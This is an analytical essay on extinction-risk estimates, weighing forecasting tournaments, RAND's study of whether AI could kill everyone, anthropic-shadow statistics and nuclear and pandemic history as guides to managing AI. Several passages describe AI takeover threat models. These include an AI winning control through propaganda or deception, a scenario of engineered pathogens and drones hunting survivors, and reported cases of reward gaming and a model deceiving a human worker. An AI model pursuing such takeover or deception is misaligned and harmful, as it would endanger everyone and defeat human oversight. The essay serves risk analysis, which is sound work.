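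The institute left pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders feared that discussing them might spread dangerous ideas. It asked about them in a survey afterwards, so those answers did not go through the same rounds of debate. The superforecasters put the risk from engineered pathogens at 0.01 percent, about 1/330 of Ord's figure. Ord's broader definition and later date explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimate is much too high. The superforecasters and Ord both gave very low figures for natural pandemics, which fits the biological limits on natural diseases.

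### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025 the American research institute RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues were sceptical of forecasts like those in the tournament. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", rather than estimate a probability. They examined whether an AI system could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

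They considered three methods: nuclear war, designed pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. They concluded that even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. Attacks on the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The farmland finding agrees with the fallout calculation for the arsenals of 2026, but it would not have been true of the arsenals of 1974.

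RAND took pathogens more seriously. Vermeer thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. An attacker would have to find and kill them while the power stations and data centres that an AI system needs might be failing for lack of workers. The report was more cautious than Vermeer's article. In the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

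The clearest threat RAND found came from industrial gases, rather than nuclear weapons or disease. Some of these gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth too hot for humans. RAND considered this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, although it was unclear why anyone would need AI to carry it out.

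An AI system would need four things to succeed by any of these methods: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary machines, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the ability to keep running without people. RAND didn't think extinction was plausible unless someone or something deliberately sought it. But it acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods. For example, a pathogen would not need to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres. This is close to Shulman's concern about wars fought with several weapons.

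RAND's hypothesis was also easy to defend, because only a conclusive scenario could refute it. An attack with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would count as an extinction-level threat, but it might not refute the hypothesis.

### Control before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce such risks, thought that RAND had asked the wrong question about AI. It argued that an AI system seeking power would not need to kill everyone, or even most people. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. An AI system might also win control through propaganda or by hiring people. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it needed. The group also saw no reason for RAND to assume that a system much more intelligent than people would use only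 the three methods its researchers had thought of.

This is a strong objection to treating RAND's results as general reassurance about AI. A ruler could stop people from using the defences that matter most in a nuclear war or pandemic, such as distance, closed borders and stored food. The Rotterdam example is weaker evidence that such control would be easy to gain or keep. Germany conquered the Netherlands with a large human army, other countries went on fighting, and the occupation ended after five years.

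RAND's narrower question is still useful for judging the weapons themselves. If an attacker trying to kill everyone would probably fail even by firing every existing warhead, a war between governments with more limited aims would be even less likely to cause extinction. This reasoning is less reassuring about designed pathogens, because RAND could not show that an attack with them would fail.

### How much the numbers are worth

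Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed the literature on human extinction in 2025. He judged that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. He knew of no credible work that described a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of extinction. He thought it was impossible to give robust probabilities for engineered pathogens, and that extinction was perhaps most plausible if they combined with other disasters. He considered extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats together.

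His verdict fits most of the estimates, but it is partly based on the same material, since he drew on Ord, on Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, and on the rival simulations of nuclear winter. Ladish cited the estimate by Oman, who belonged to the group whose climate simulations Ladish was assessing. Ladish thought fewer than 15 papers on nuclear winter existed when he wrote, most of them from that group. If the group's models are wrong in an important way, many of the estimates will be wrong too.

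Nobody has a track record with probabilities this small. The chance of reaching 2100 without a nuclear extinction is 99.93 percent if the superforecasters are right and 99.45 percent if the experts are. Surviving to 2100 would therefore be almost no evidence of which group had judged the danger better.

The tournament's organisers tried to address this by rewarding people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. Those who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. But Hadshar pointed out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasting together. They may have succeeded more because they knew one another than because they understood the risks.

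Short-range questions test forecasters' accuracy more directly. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would by then reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so it gives no reason to prefer the high or the low figures. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the "gold standard"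 for estimating future biological catastrophes. The tournament may be the best available source, but that is a low standard because nobody can check its long-term estimates.

The wording of a question can also change the answer considerably. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI, depending on the wording. Earlier estimates for nuclear war ranged more than 300-fold, from 0.005 to 1.58 percent. The lower figure is Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's estimate for what they called an "infinite impact" by 2115, and the higher is Michael Aird's estimate of nuclear war's contribution to existential risk by 2100. Neither is strictly an estimate of extinction.

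Even a single group's estimates may be inconsistent. The superforecasters' separate estimates of extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and causes unrelated to human activity add up to about 0.47 percent by 2100. When they were asked in the tournament about extinction from all causes, their median estimate was 1 percent. They may have been allowing for unlisted dangers or for several disasters at once, but medians don't have to add up, and people often find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart.

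## What survival can prove statistically

Nobody can check forecasts of such small risks, so many people argue instead that surviving eight decades of nuclear weapons and every pandemic so far is a sign that humanity manages dangers well. The strength of that argument depends on how likely humanity would have been to survive if it had managed those dangers badly.

### Survival and peace as evidence

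Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. This is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if a rival is true. Someone's odds between the two explanations after seeing the evidence should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that careful management makes nuclear war 10 percent likely over some period, poor management makes it 80 percent likely, and one such war in 1,000 causes extinction. The chance that humanity survives the period is 1 − 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9999 with careful management and 1 − 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.9992 with poor management. The likelihood ratio is 1.0007, so survival would raise a person's confidence that management was careful from 50 percent to 50.02 percent.

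The absence of war is much better evidence of careful management. The chance of avoiding war is 0.9 with careful management and 0.2 with poor management, a ratio of 4.5 to 1, which would raise the same person's confidence from 50 to 82 percent. Once they know that no war happened, survival adds nothing, because humanity would have survived a period without nuclear war under either kind of management. The evidence therefore concerns people's ability to avoid war rather than extinction.

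Even a ratio of 4.5 to 1 is modest, and it depends on the assumed probabilities. If poor management made war only 30 percent likely, the ratio would be 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Close calls are also evidence against careful management. If, among worlds that avoid war, a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is twice as likely under poor management as under careful management, the ratio of 4.5 to 1 halves to 2.25 to 1.

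### Pandemics that did happen

The same test gives a different result for pandemics, because several ran their course. In 1347 nobody knew what caused plague, and no government could have stopped it from crossing Europe. Humanity survived mainly because the disease left many people alive and didn't reach everyone.

Suppose good management during a pandemic halves the chance of extinction, from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. Survival is then only 1.000001 times as likely with good management as without it, so surviving is almost no evidence of good management. Death rates are much better evidence, as the contrast between Australia and Western Samoa in 1918 shows.

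Survival alone is also weak evidence that past pandemics posed no threat of extinction. If three pandemics had each carried a 10 percent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 73 percent chance of surviving all three (0.9³). The death tolls are more reassuring, since roughly nine-tenths of humanity survived even the worst of them.

### Histories that nobody could observe

Arguing from survival is also difficult because nobody would be here to count a catastrophe that had killed everyone. The history people observe may therefore be unusually lucky. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. The "shadow" is the set of histories that no observer could find in their own past.

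Their main example also appears in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007). Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50 percent chance of a huge volcanic eruption during some period, and an eruption leaves people alive 10 percent of the time. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, 50 have one and survive it, and 450 have one that kills everyone. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

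In general, if the chance of an eruption is *P* and the chance of surviving one is *Q*, the share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The gap widens as the eruptions become deadlier. If only 1 percent of planets survived an eruption, 5 of the 505 planets with observers would have one in their past, and the true chance of an eruption would be about 50 times the share those observers saw. If no planet could survive an eruption, no observer would find one in their planet's past. Ćirković and his co-authors wrote that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

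In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom had raised the same worry about catastrophes that could destroy the whole Earth. If intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to appear, they argued, then Earth's long survival can't rule out that similar planets usually lose all life every 1,000 years. To avoid this bias, they used the date of Earth's formation. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before one struck. Because Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, they concluded with 95 percent confidence that the catastrophes happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average.

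### Thomas's objection

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argued that the bias doesn't exist. He accepted that survivors see fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest, but pointed out that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose a planet's inhabitants look back over a longer record of 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. As before, an eruption leaves people alive 10 percent of the time.

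| Evidence | Chance if eruptions are common (1 in 2) | Chance if eruptions are rare (1 in 11) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for rare |
| They find exactly one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for common |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for rare |

Eruptions are probably rare once survival is taken into account, although the middle row alone would suggest that they are probably common, as the anthropic shadow argument does. The final ratio of 72 to 1 is the same as the one from flipping a coin 11 times, seeing one head, and comparing a 1 in 11 chance of heads with a 1 in 2 chance. The chance that the eruption was fatal doesn't affect the ratio, because it is the same under both explanations once the number of eruptions is fixed.

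Thomas argued that people can use their own existence as evidence, even though they could never have observed the alternative. In Thomas's example, a Martian named Jill faces no danger of extinction and studies the Earth from a distance. She could have seen a fatal eruption there, so nobody would object to her treating the Earth's survival as evidence. A person on Earth who knows the same facts should reach the same conclusion, because knowing that one is the human rather than the Martian reveals nothing about volcanoes.

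Thomas also compared two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who looks for 100-year-olds on the diet learns nothing from the fact that none of them died of a heart attack earlier. But if the researcher picks ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence for the diet. In the anthropic shadow argument, humanity is like the first group. Thomas thought that this comparison needed to be justified, and that the calculation supported the opposite conclusion.

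Thomas's reasoning depends on a disputed assumption about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Someone might know the chance of a fatal eruption but not yet know which person in history they are. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, so learning their own identity could change how likely they think an eruption was. They can match their beliefs to the known chance before or after learning who they are, but not always both. Thomas thought that in ordinary situations they should match afterwards, and he acknowledged that other philosophers disagree. His position seems stronger because it doesn't require people to ignore the most informative row of the table.

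### What this means for the absence of nuclear war

How much the dispute matters for nuclear war depends on how many people a war would have killed. If nearly every possible war would have left survivors, people would almost always be here to remember one. If 1,000 badly managed worlds each have an 80 percent chance of war, about 200 will avoid it. If one war in 1,000 causes extinction, about 999 worlds will still have people in them, and about 20 percent of those will have had no war. That matches the true chance of avoiding war, so the inhabitants' history isn't misleading.

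If every war killed everyone, only the 200 peaceful worlds would still have observers. All of these observers would see a history without nuclear war, as would all the observers in well managed worlds. Someone who refused to count their own existence as evidence would then learn nothing about management from the absence of war, but Thomas would still count that absence as evidence at 4.5 to 1. The table shows the cases in between.

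| Chance that a nuclear war kills everyone | Evidence from survival alone | Evidence from no war, if existence counts | Evidence from no war, if existence doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0007 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.08 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.6 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 100% | 4.5 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Every ratio in the table favours careful management except the last, 1 to 1, which favours neither explanation. Most experts give a low probability that a nuclear war would cause extinction, and at those probabilities the two sides of the philosophical dispute get practically the same answer. Even a war with survivors could have left far fewer people to look back on it, so someone who gives more weight to histories with more observers might still find some bias. But this bias affects the record of no nuclear war much less than it would affect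 a record of no extinction.

### The bound on natural extinction

Humans have lived with volcanoes, asteroids and disease for much longer than with nuclear weapons. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to estimate an upper bound on the extinction risk from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones.

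They assumed a constant yearly extinction risk *μ*, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). The genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and their extinct relatives, is about 2 million years old. If the yearly risk were 1 in 870,000, the chance of lasting that long would be 10 percent, and any higher risk would make it lower. The table gives this limit for three starting dates, along with a stricter test, the risk at which the chance of survival would be one in a million.

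| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors were almost certain that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 14,000 a year. They held their best-known limit, 1 in 870,000 a year, with modest confidence. Both numbers are upper limits, and the risk could be far lower. The stronger limit also depends on treating the whole genus *Homo* as one surviving line, although several species within it died out, including *Homo erectus* after more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* after about 700,000.

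### Testing the bound for bias

If early humans needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, anyone able to study fossils would find a long history of human survival, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could weaken their result, using four models of how humans became capable of studying their past: a single chance event, a chance event that became more likely over time, a series of steps, and a process that always took the same amount of time.

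If becoming observers depended on a single chance event, the bias could change the limits by no more than a factor of two, however unlikely the event was. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so early. If humans typically died out after 1,000 years but needed a million years on average to become observers, those who succeeded would usually have done so within about 1,000 years, and their history would be much shorter than humanity's 200,000 years.

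The fixed-time model gave the opposite result. If becoming an observer always takes 200,000 years, every observer has survived at least that long, so on this analysis the survival record provides no information about the risk. The record could be almost as uninformative under the models with rising chances or many steps if they made early success nearly impossible.

Snyder-Beattie's group found such certainty implausible. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million. (They gave 1 in 200 million, apparently a slip, but it doesn't affect the argument.) Anyone who accepts that humans were this lucky should also allow that they may have developed science unusually early. Archaeology suggests that the timing of human advances did vary. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years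 before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas considered even this correction unnecessary. In the four models, observers are certain to appear eventually, so only the length of the record counts as evidence. But if observers need a long, safe past, their existence is already evidence of low risk. When Thomas included that evidence, he got the original limits again, even in the fixed-time model.

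Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on humans having been lucky. Humans can study the extinctions of other species, so those extinctions are less subject to the bias. Mammal species disappear at rates of up to about 1.8 per million species each year, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. If humans had survived the Toba eruption only by luck, the great apes might also show signs of a population crash around that time, but most of them don't.

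These comparisons support the more cautious limits better than the strongest one, which is 1 in 870,000 per year. The highest extinction rate for mammals is above that, at about 1 in 560,000 per year. But humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they live in more places and eat more kinds of food.

### Natural disease, modern dependence and weapons

The bound covers natural disease, volcanoes and asteroids because people have faced all three throughout their history. But it applies today only if these dangers haven't become worse.

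The estimate ignores how ancient threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, raised this problem in 2023, as Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Prehistoric people didn't need imported fuel, electricity or fertiliser, so an eruption that barely affected them could starve a modern city. Travel can also carry a disease to people it would once never have reached, which Snyder-Beattie's group recognised as a borderline case. But there are far more people now, and they have medicine and stored food.

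Humanity's past survival still limits how much such changes could matter. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious limit allows, and 870 times as dangerous as the strongest. Baum's caution is a good reason to be less than certain that the 1 in 870,000 limit holds today, though most of what he had in mind would threaten civilisation long before it threatened the species.

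The bound does not cover nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. Only 81 of the two million years without extinction included nuclear weapons, and applying the same formula to 81 years gives an upper limit of about 1 in 35 on the yearly risk of extinction. Survival over so short a period cannot rule out even a high yearly risk, so any lower figure has to come from evidence about what a nuclear war would do.

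Snyder-Beattie's group illustrated the difference with the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the lower of those odds would put the risk of extinction in 1962 at 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious limit on natural risk and about 290 times the strongest. The 1 in 1,000 was an assumption, and 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year. But with Oman's lowest estimate of 1 in 100,000, the risk that year would still have been 1 in 300,000, nearly three times the strongest limit for all natural causes combined.

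## What the record implies about managing AI

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has drawn opposite lessons about AI from the same history. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (2023), he wrote that the best reason to think people could manage the risks was that "we have done it before". In August 2026 he published a much gloomier essay, abridged as *Guest essay*, in which he called comparisons with past innovations "misleading" because nobody has experience of a technology that can spread so quickly or can think and move like a person.

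The history of nuclear weapons and pandemics had hardly changed in those three years, but Gates had changed his mind about AI, which was improving much faster than he expected, and about the companies building it.

### The argument from past success

*Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) describes the examples Gates relied on at the time. Gates noted that people adopted speed limits, licences and drunk-driving laws instead of banning cars. He also credited the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons with preventing the all-out war his generation had feared.

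Cars are a good example of learning from harm, because each crash killed few people and lawmakers had decades of crashes to study. Nuclear weapons are a weaker example. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, eight years after the Cuban missile crisis, and allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to keep their weapons. The all-out war people feared was between those two countries, so fear of retaliation, careful leaders and luck probably did more to prevent it than the treaty.

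Miron's *Will AI Destroy the World?* starts from a 1946 warning by Albert Einstein's committee of atomic scientists that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". They haven't, and Miron would bet that AI won't either. He thinks catastrophic predictions about technology usually overestimate the harm and underestimate how well people adapt. But of the six failed predictions he lists, only this one and a 1960s panic about automation were fears of harm. The other four underestimated home computers, the internet and the iPhone, so they are a better reason to expect large effects from AI than small ones.

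Exaggerated fears of new weapons are older than the atomic bomb. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), nearly every Western thinker after the First World War worried that another war with ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Civilisation survived, but the Second World War killed tens of millions of people, so a failed prediction of doom does not show that people handled the danger well.

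In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan gives a reason to expect that AI will be managed successfully. In 1955 John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped develop the atomic bomb, warned that by 1980 the world would be "dangerously small" for the explosives people could make. The world has since grown much richer, and Krishnan reports that deaths in wars have declined. He thinks engineers make technology safe as they build it, because nobody would drive a car that sometimes blew up or turned the wrong way. This gives companies a strong incentive to fix faults that their customers notice, but less incentive to reduce dangers to everyone else. Nuclear weapons, for example, threatened people who had not bought them.

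Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI at Princeton, make a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They emphasise resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In the internet's early years, self-spreading programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Attackers had the advantage for a while, but defenders caught up without governments restricting access to computers. Software companies made browsers and operating systems safer, paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at repairing them.

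### When it matters that nobody faced extinction

Many people who worry about AI reply that none of these hazards could have killed everyone. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND found that even using today's entire nuclear arsenal would probably leave survivors. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, gives a reason to think AI could be different. It forecasts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and will become so capable that present-day calculations about what it can't do will no longer apply.

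The evidence on fallout, soot and food suggests that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction even when arsenals were at their largest, though not impossible. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the American security research institute CSIS, disagrees. It claims that only nuclear war posed a real existential threat and that fears about AI are an imitation of it. But the war it describes, with hundreds of millions dead and entire economies destroyed, would be a global catastrophe rather than extinction.

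Even if no earlier hazard could have killed everyone, how useful the past is as a guide to AI depends on what someone wants to predict.

| Claim about AI | Closest past evidence | Does it matter that earlier hazards could not kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity will survive whatever it builds | Humanity survived 81 years of nuclear weapons and every pandemic | Yes, because people would have survived anyway |
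| Leaders will avoid an act they believe would be catastrophic | No nuclear attack since 1945 | Very little, because leaders acted on what they believed |
| Developers will find the worst dangers before they build | Scientists overlooked the smoke from burning cities until 1982 | No, because they could have overlooked a deadlier effect in the same way |
| People will learn from the first disaster | Traffic laws, quarantine, safer software | Yes, because nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone |

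The usual reply is therefore right about the first claim. But the absence of nuclear war can be fairly good evidence about how leaders behave, even if no such war could have caused extinction.

### What leaders believed

The idea that humanity could die out was familiar long before 1945. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* discusses Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), which follows the only survivor of a worldwide plague. In the nuclear age, heads of government began to talk in similar terms. President Kennedy told the United Nations in September 1961 that people had to end war or "war will put an end to mankind". In a 1985 interview with the New York Times, President Reagan cited scientists who thought a nuclear war could wipe out the Earth as people knew it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later recalled that research on nuclear winter had strongly motivated him to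 act.

Leaders also took steps to reduce the danger. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Public speeches are imperfect evidence of private beliefs, and leaders had other reasons for both agreements. But the tens of millions of American deaths projected in Kennedy's 1961 briefing were reason enough to avoid a nuclear war, even for leaders who didn't believe it would cause extinction.

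People who believe a danger is extreme can also become more reckless. According to Krishnan, von Neumann was so sure the Soviet Union would attack once it had the bomb that he advocated bombing Moscow first. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could repeat the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. A government convinced that the first country to build powerful AI would rule the world might take risks it would otherwise refuse.

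Cold War leaders were also much better at not using nuclear weapons than at not building them. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed that the United Nations control nuclear resources. Manuel's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* treats the proposal as a precedent for wise leadership on AI. But the two superpowers never agreed on terms, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years later. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for 25 years after Kennedy's speech.

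A government can keep a nuclear missile for decades without launching it, but a company builds an AI system in order to use it. If the system is dangerous enough, training or testing it could already be the fatal step. People may therefore learn less about AI from the restraint in using nuclear weapons, which is the more encouraging half of the record, than from the decades of building them.

### Warnings and luck

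By 2026 Gates thought the AI industry was failing the kind of test he had once expected it to pass. He told the New York Times, in an interview that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), that companies had ignored milestones they once said would call for more caution. His examples were AI systems escaping their creators' control and producing recipes for biological weapons. He said people in the industry were very worried in private but kept quiet because they were trying to raise money. Gates is freer to say this because he no longer runs a company, though he didn't name anyone.

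Alice, the pessimist in *People will try to make ASI*, has similar doubts about humanity as a whole. Judging by people's record on earlier threats, she rejects the optimist's prediction that small AI catastrophes will come first and lead people to coordinate.

The history of nuclear winter is strong evidence for Alice's side. For 37 years after Hiroshima, governments built tens of thousands of weapons without knowing that smoke from burning cities might starve billions of people. The Academy's 1975 study missed the danger, and Crutzen and Birks found it by chance. Nobody had checked for this danger before building the weapons, even if later research shows that the soot estimates are much too high.

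Physicists set a better precedent three years before the first nuclear test, when they considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. This is the closest anyone came to handling a possible extinction correctly in advance. But the people checking the danger were also building the bomb, and they worked in secret. The problem was also unusually clear, because it came down to comparing two amounts of energy. Nobody has an equally simple calculation for how an AI system will behave.

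Luck is harder to identify than a missed warning. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were coming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. He showed good judgement, but it was partly luck that someone with that judgement was on duty. Close calls are evidence against the idea that careful systems kept the peace, although somebody did stop each one.

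Pandemics have made some people less confident in institutions for a different reason. Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, writes that he used to expect fears about AI to fade, as earlier fears of railways and bicycles had. After Covid-19 he came to doubt that modern institutions could manage uncertainty "without amplifying it". His essay appeared at the Brownstone Institute, a group known for opposing lockdowns, and his complaint is more about overreaction than neglect. If Bate is right, governments might restrict useful AI for poor reasons, whereas Gates's view implies that they will restrict dangerous AI too late. We can't tell which mistake to expect from a poor record of management alone.

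### Errors that leave nobody to correct them

Most of the successes in this history came after failures. Societies learned to make cars safer from crashes, and software safer from attacks. If each serious failure has the same chance *q* of killing everyone, the average number of survivable failures before the fatal one is

(1 − *q*) / *q*

If *q*, the chance that a catastrophe causes extinction, is 1 in 1,000, people survive an average of 999 catastrophes they can learn from. If it is 1 in 6, they survive an average of five. The superforecasters' estimates implied roughly five for AI catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, and about 53 for nuclear catastrophes. Nobody would want to learn from even one disaster of that size, and on these estimates the first AI catastrophe would have roughly a 1 in 6 chance of causing extinction.

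Smaller AI failures are much more common and almost never fatal, so they offer far more practice. But *q* probably rises as systems become more capable. Brookings describes an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race but went in circles collecting points, and a model that tricked a human worker into solving a test meant to keep machines out. Such systems can do only limited damage when they pursue the wrong goal. A correction that works on them might fail on a much more capable system, and the developers might not find out until it was too late.

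*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also compares what might follow extinction by AI with what might follow extinction from other causes. If something other than AI wiped out humanity, intelligent life might recover during the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable. If a powerful AI system killed everyone, it might control the future permanently. This difference makes extinction by AI potentially worse, but doesn't make it more likely.

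### Adversaries that plan

Refuges work in large part because viruses and soot from a nuclear war don't seek out survivors. This also makes the chances of scattered groups dying out partly independent, which supports the hope that at least one of many such groups would survive.

An intelligent adversary could change that. The forecast *AI 2027* includes a scenario in which an AI system releases biological weapons that infect almost everyone unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones find and kill the few people left in bunkers and submarines. In this scenario, even a large number of unconnected refuges would not protect people, because the same drones would attack them all.

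A critic who quoted this passage in the newsletter From the New World attributed it more to mental illness than to evidence. The critic also argued that research progress tends to follow an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. AI progress may well do the same. But the scenario requires only that AI become capable of carrying out the attack, and progress could level off before or after that point.

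The risk also depends on an AI system's motives. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, some forecasters think an AI system might not bother to attack remote populations. That seems plausible if those people couldn't interfere with its plans, but it is less reassuring if the system later wanted their land or thought they might recover and oppose it. Vermeer's team thought extinction would take a deliberate effort, but Vermeer added in Scientific American that someone might unintentionally build an AI system with that aim and all the abilities needed to achieve it.

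People have always planned the use of nuclear weapons too, and American officers chose their targets with great care. The difference is that these planners wanted to win a war or prevent one, and they knew their own families could die in the retaliation. *Lessons from the Cold War*, which considers whether nuclear deterrence could be a model for AI strategy, acknowledges that an advanced AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, would have goals of its own. Deterrence works on an opponent who values something the other side can threaten. Nobody knows what an AI system would value, or whether people could credibly threaten it.

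### Whether AI would allow time for correction

Optimists reply that harm from AI may arrive gradually. Bhidé (2024) says AI is more like telephones and vaccines, which many people improved over a long period, than like nuclear weapons. Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, he summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track".

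If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will bring gradual change, as an ordinary technology would, the record of cars and computers becomes much more relevant. Governments would see many limited disasters before any large one, and people could fix the worst problems as they appeared. Their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, warns that drastic measures against an imagined superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be ordinary. The paper doesn't claim that progress will stop at the level it describes, or predict what would come afterwards, so its case for gradual change covers only part of the future that worries the pessimists.

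Slow adoption also protects people from some harms better than others. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, and that delay gives its staff time to adjust. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their later essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for such reorganisation. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction. It says they may be roughly right about jobs in 2035, but calls biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk.

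Their answer for biological weapons is to tighten controls on the steps that come after obtaining a recipe. Someone with a recipe still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments can track dangerous supplies. These measures would help whether or not AI had written the recipe. They would be less useful against an AI system that could manipulate many people into each doing a harmless-looking part of the work.

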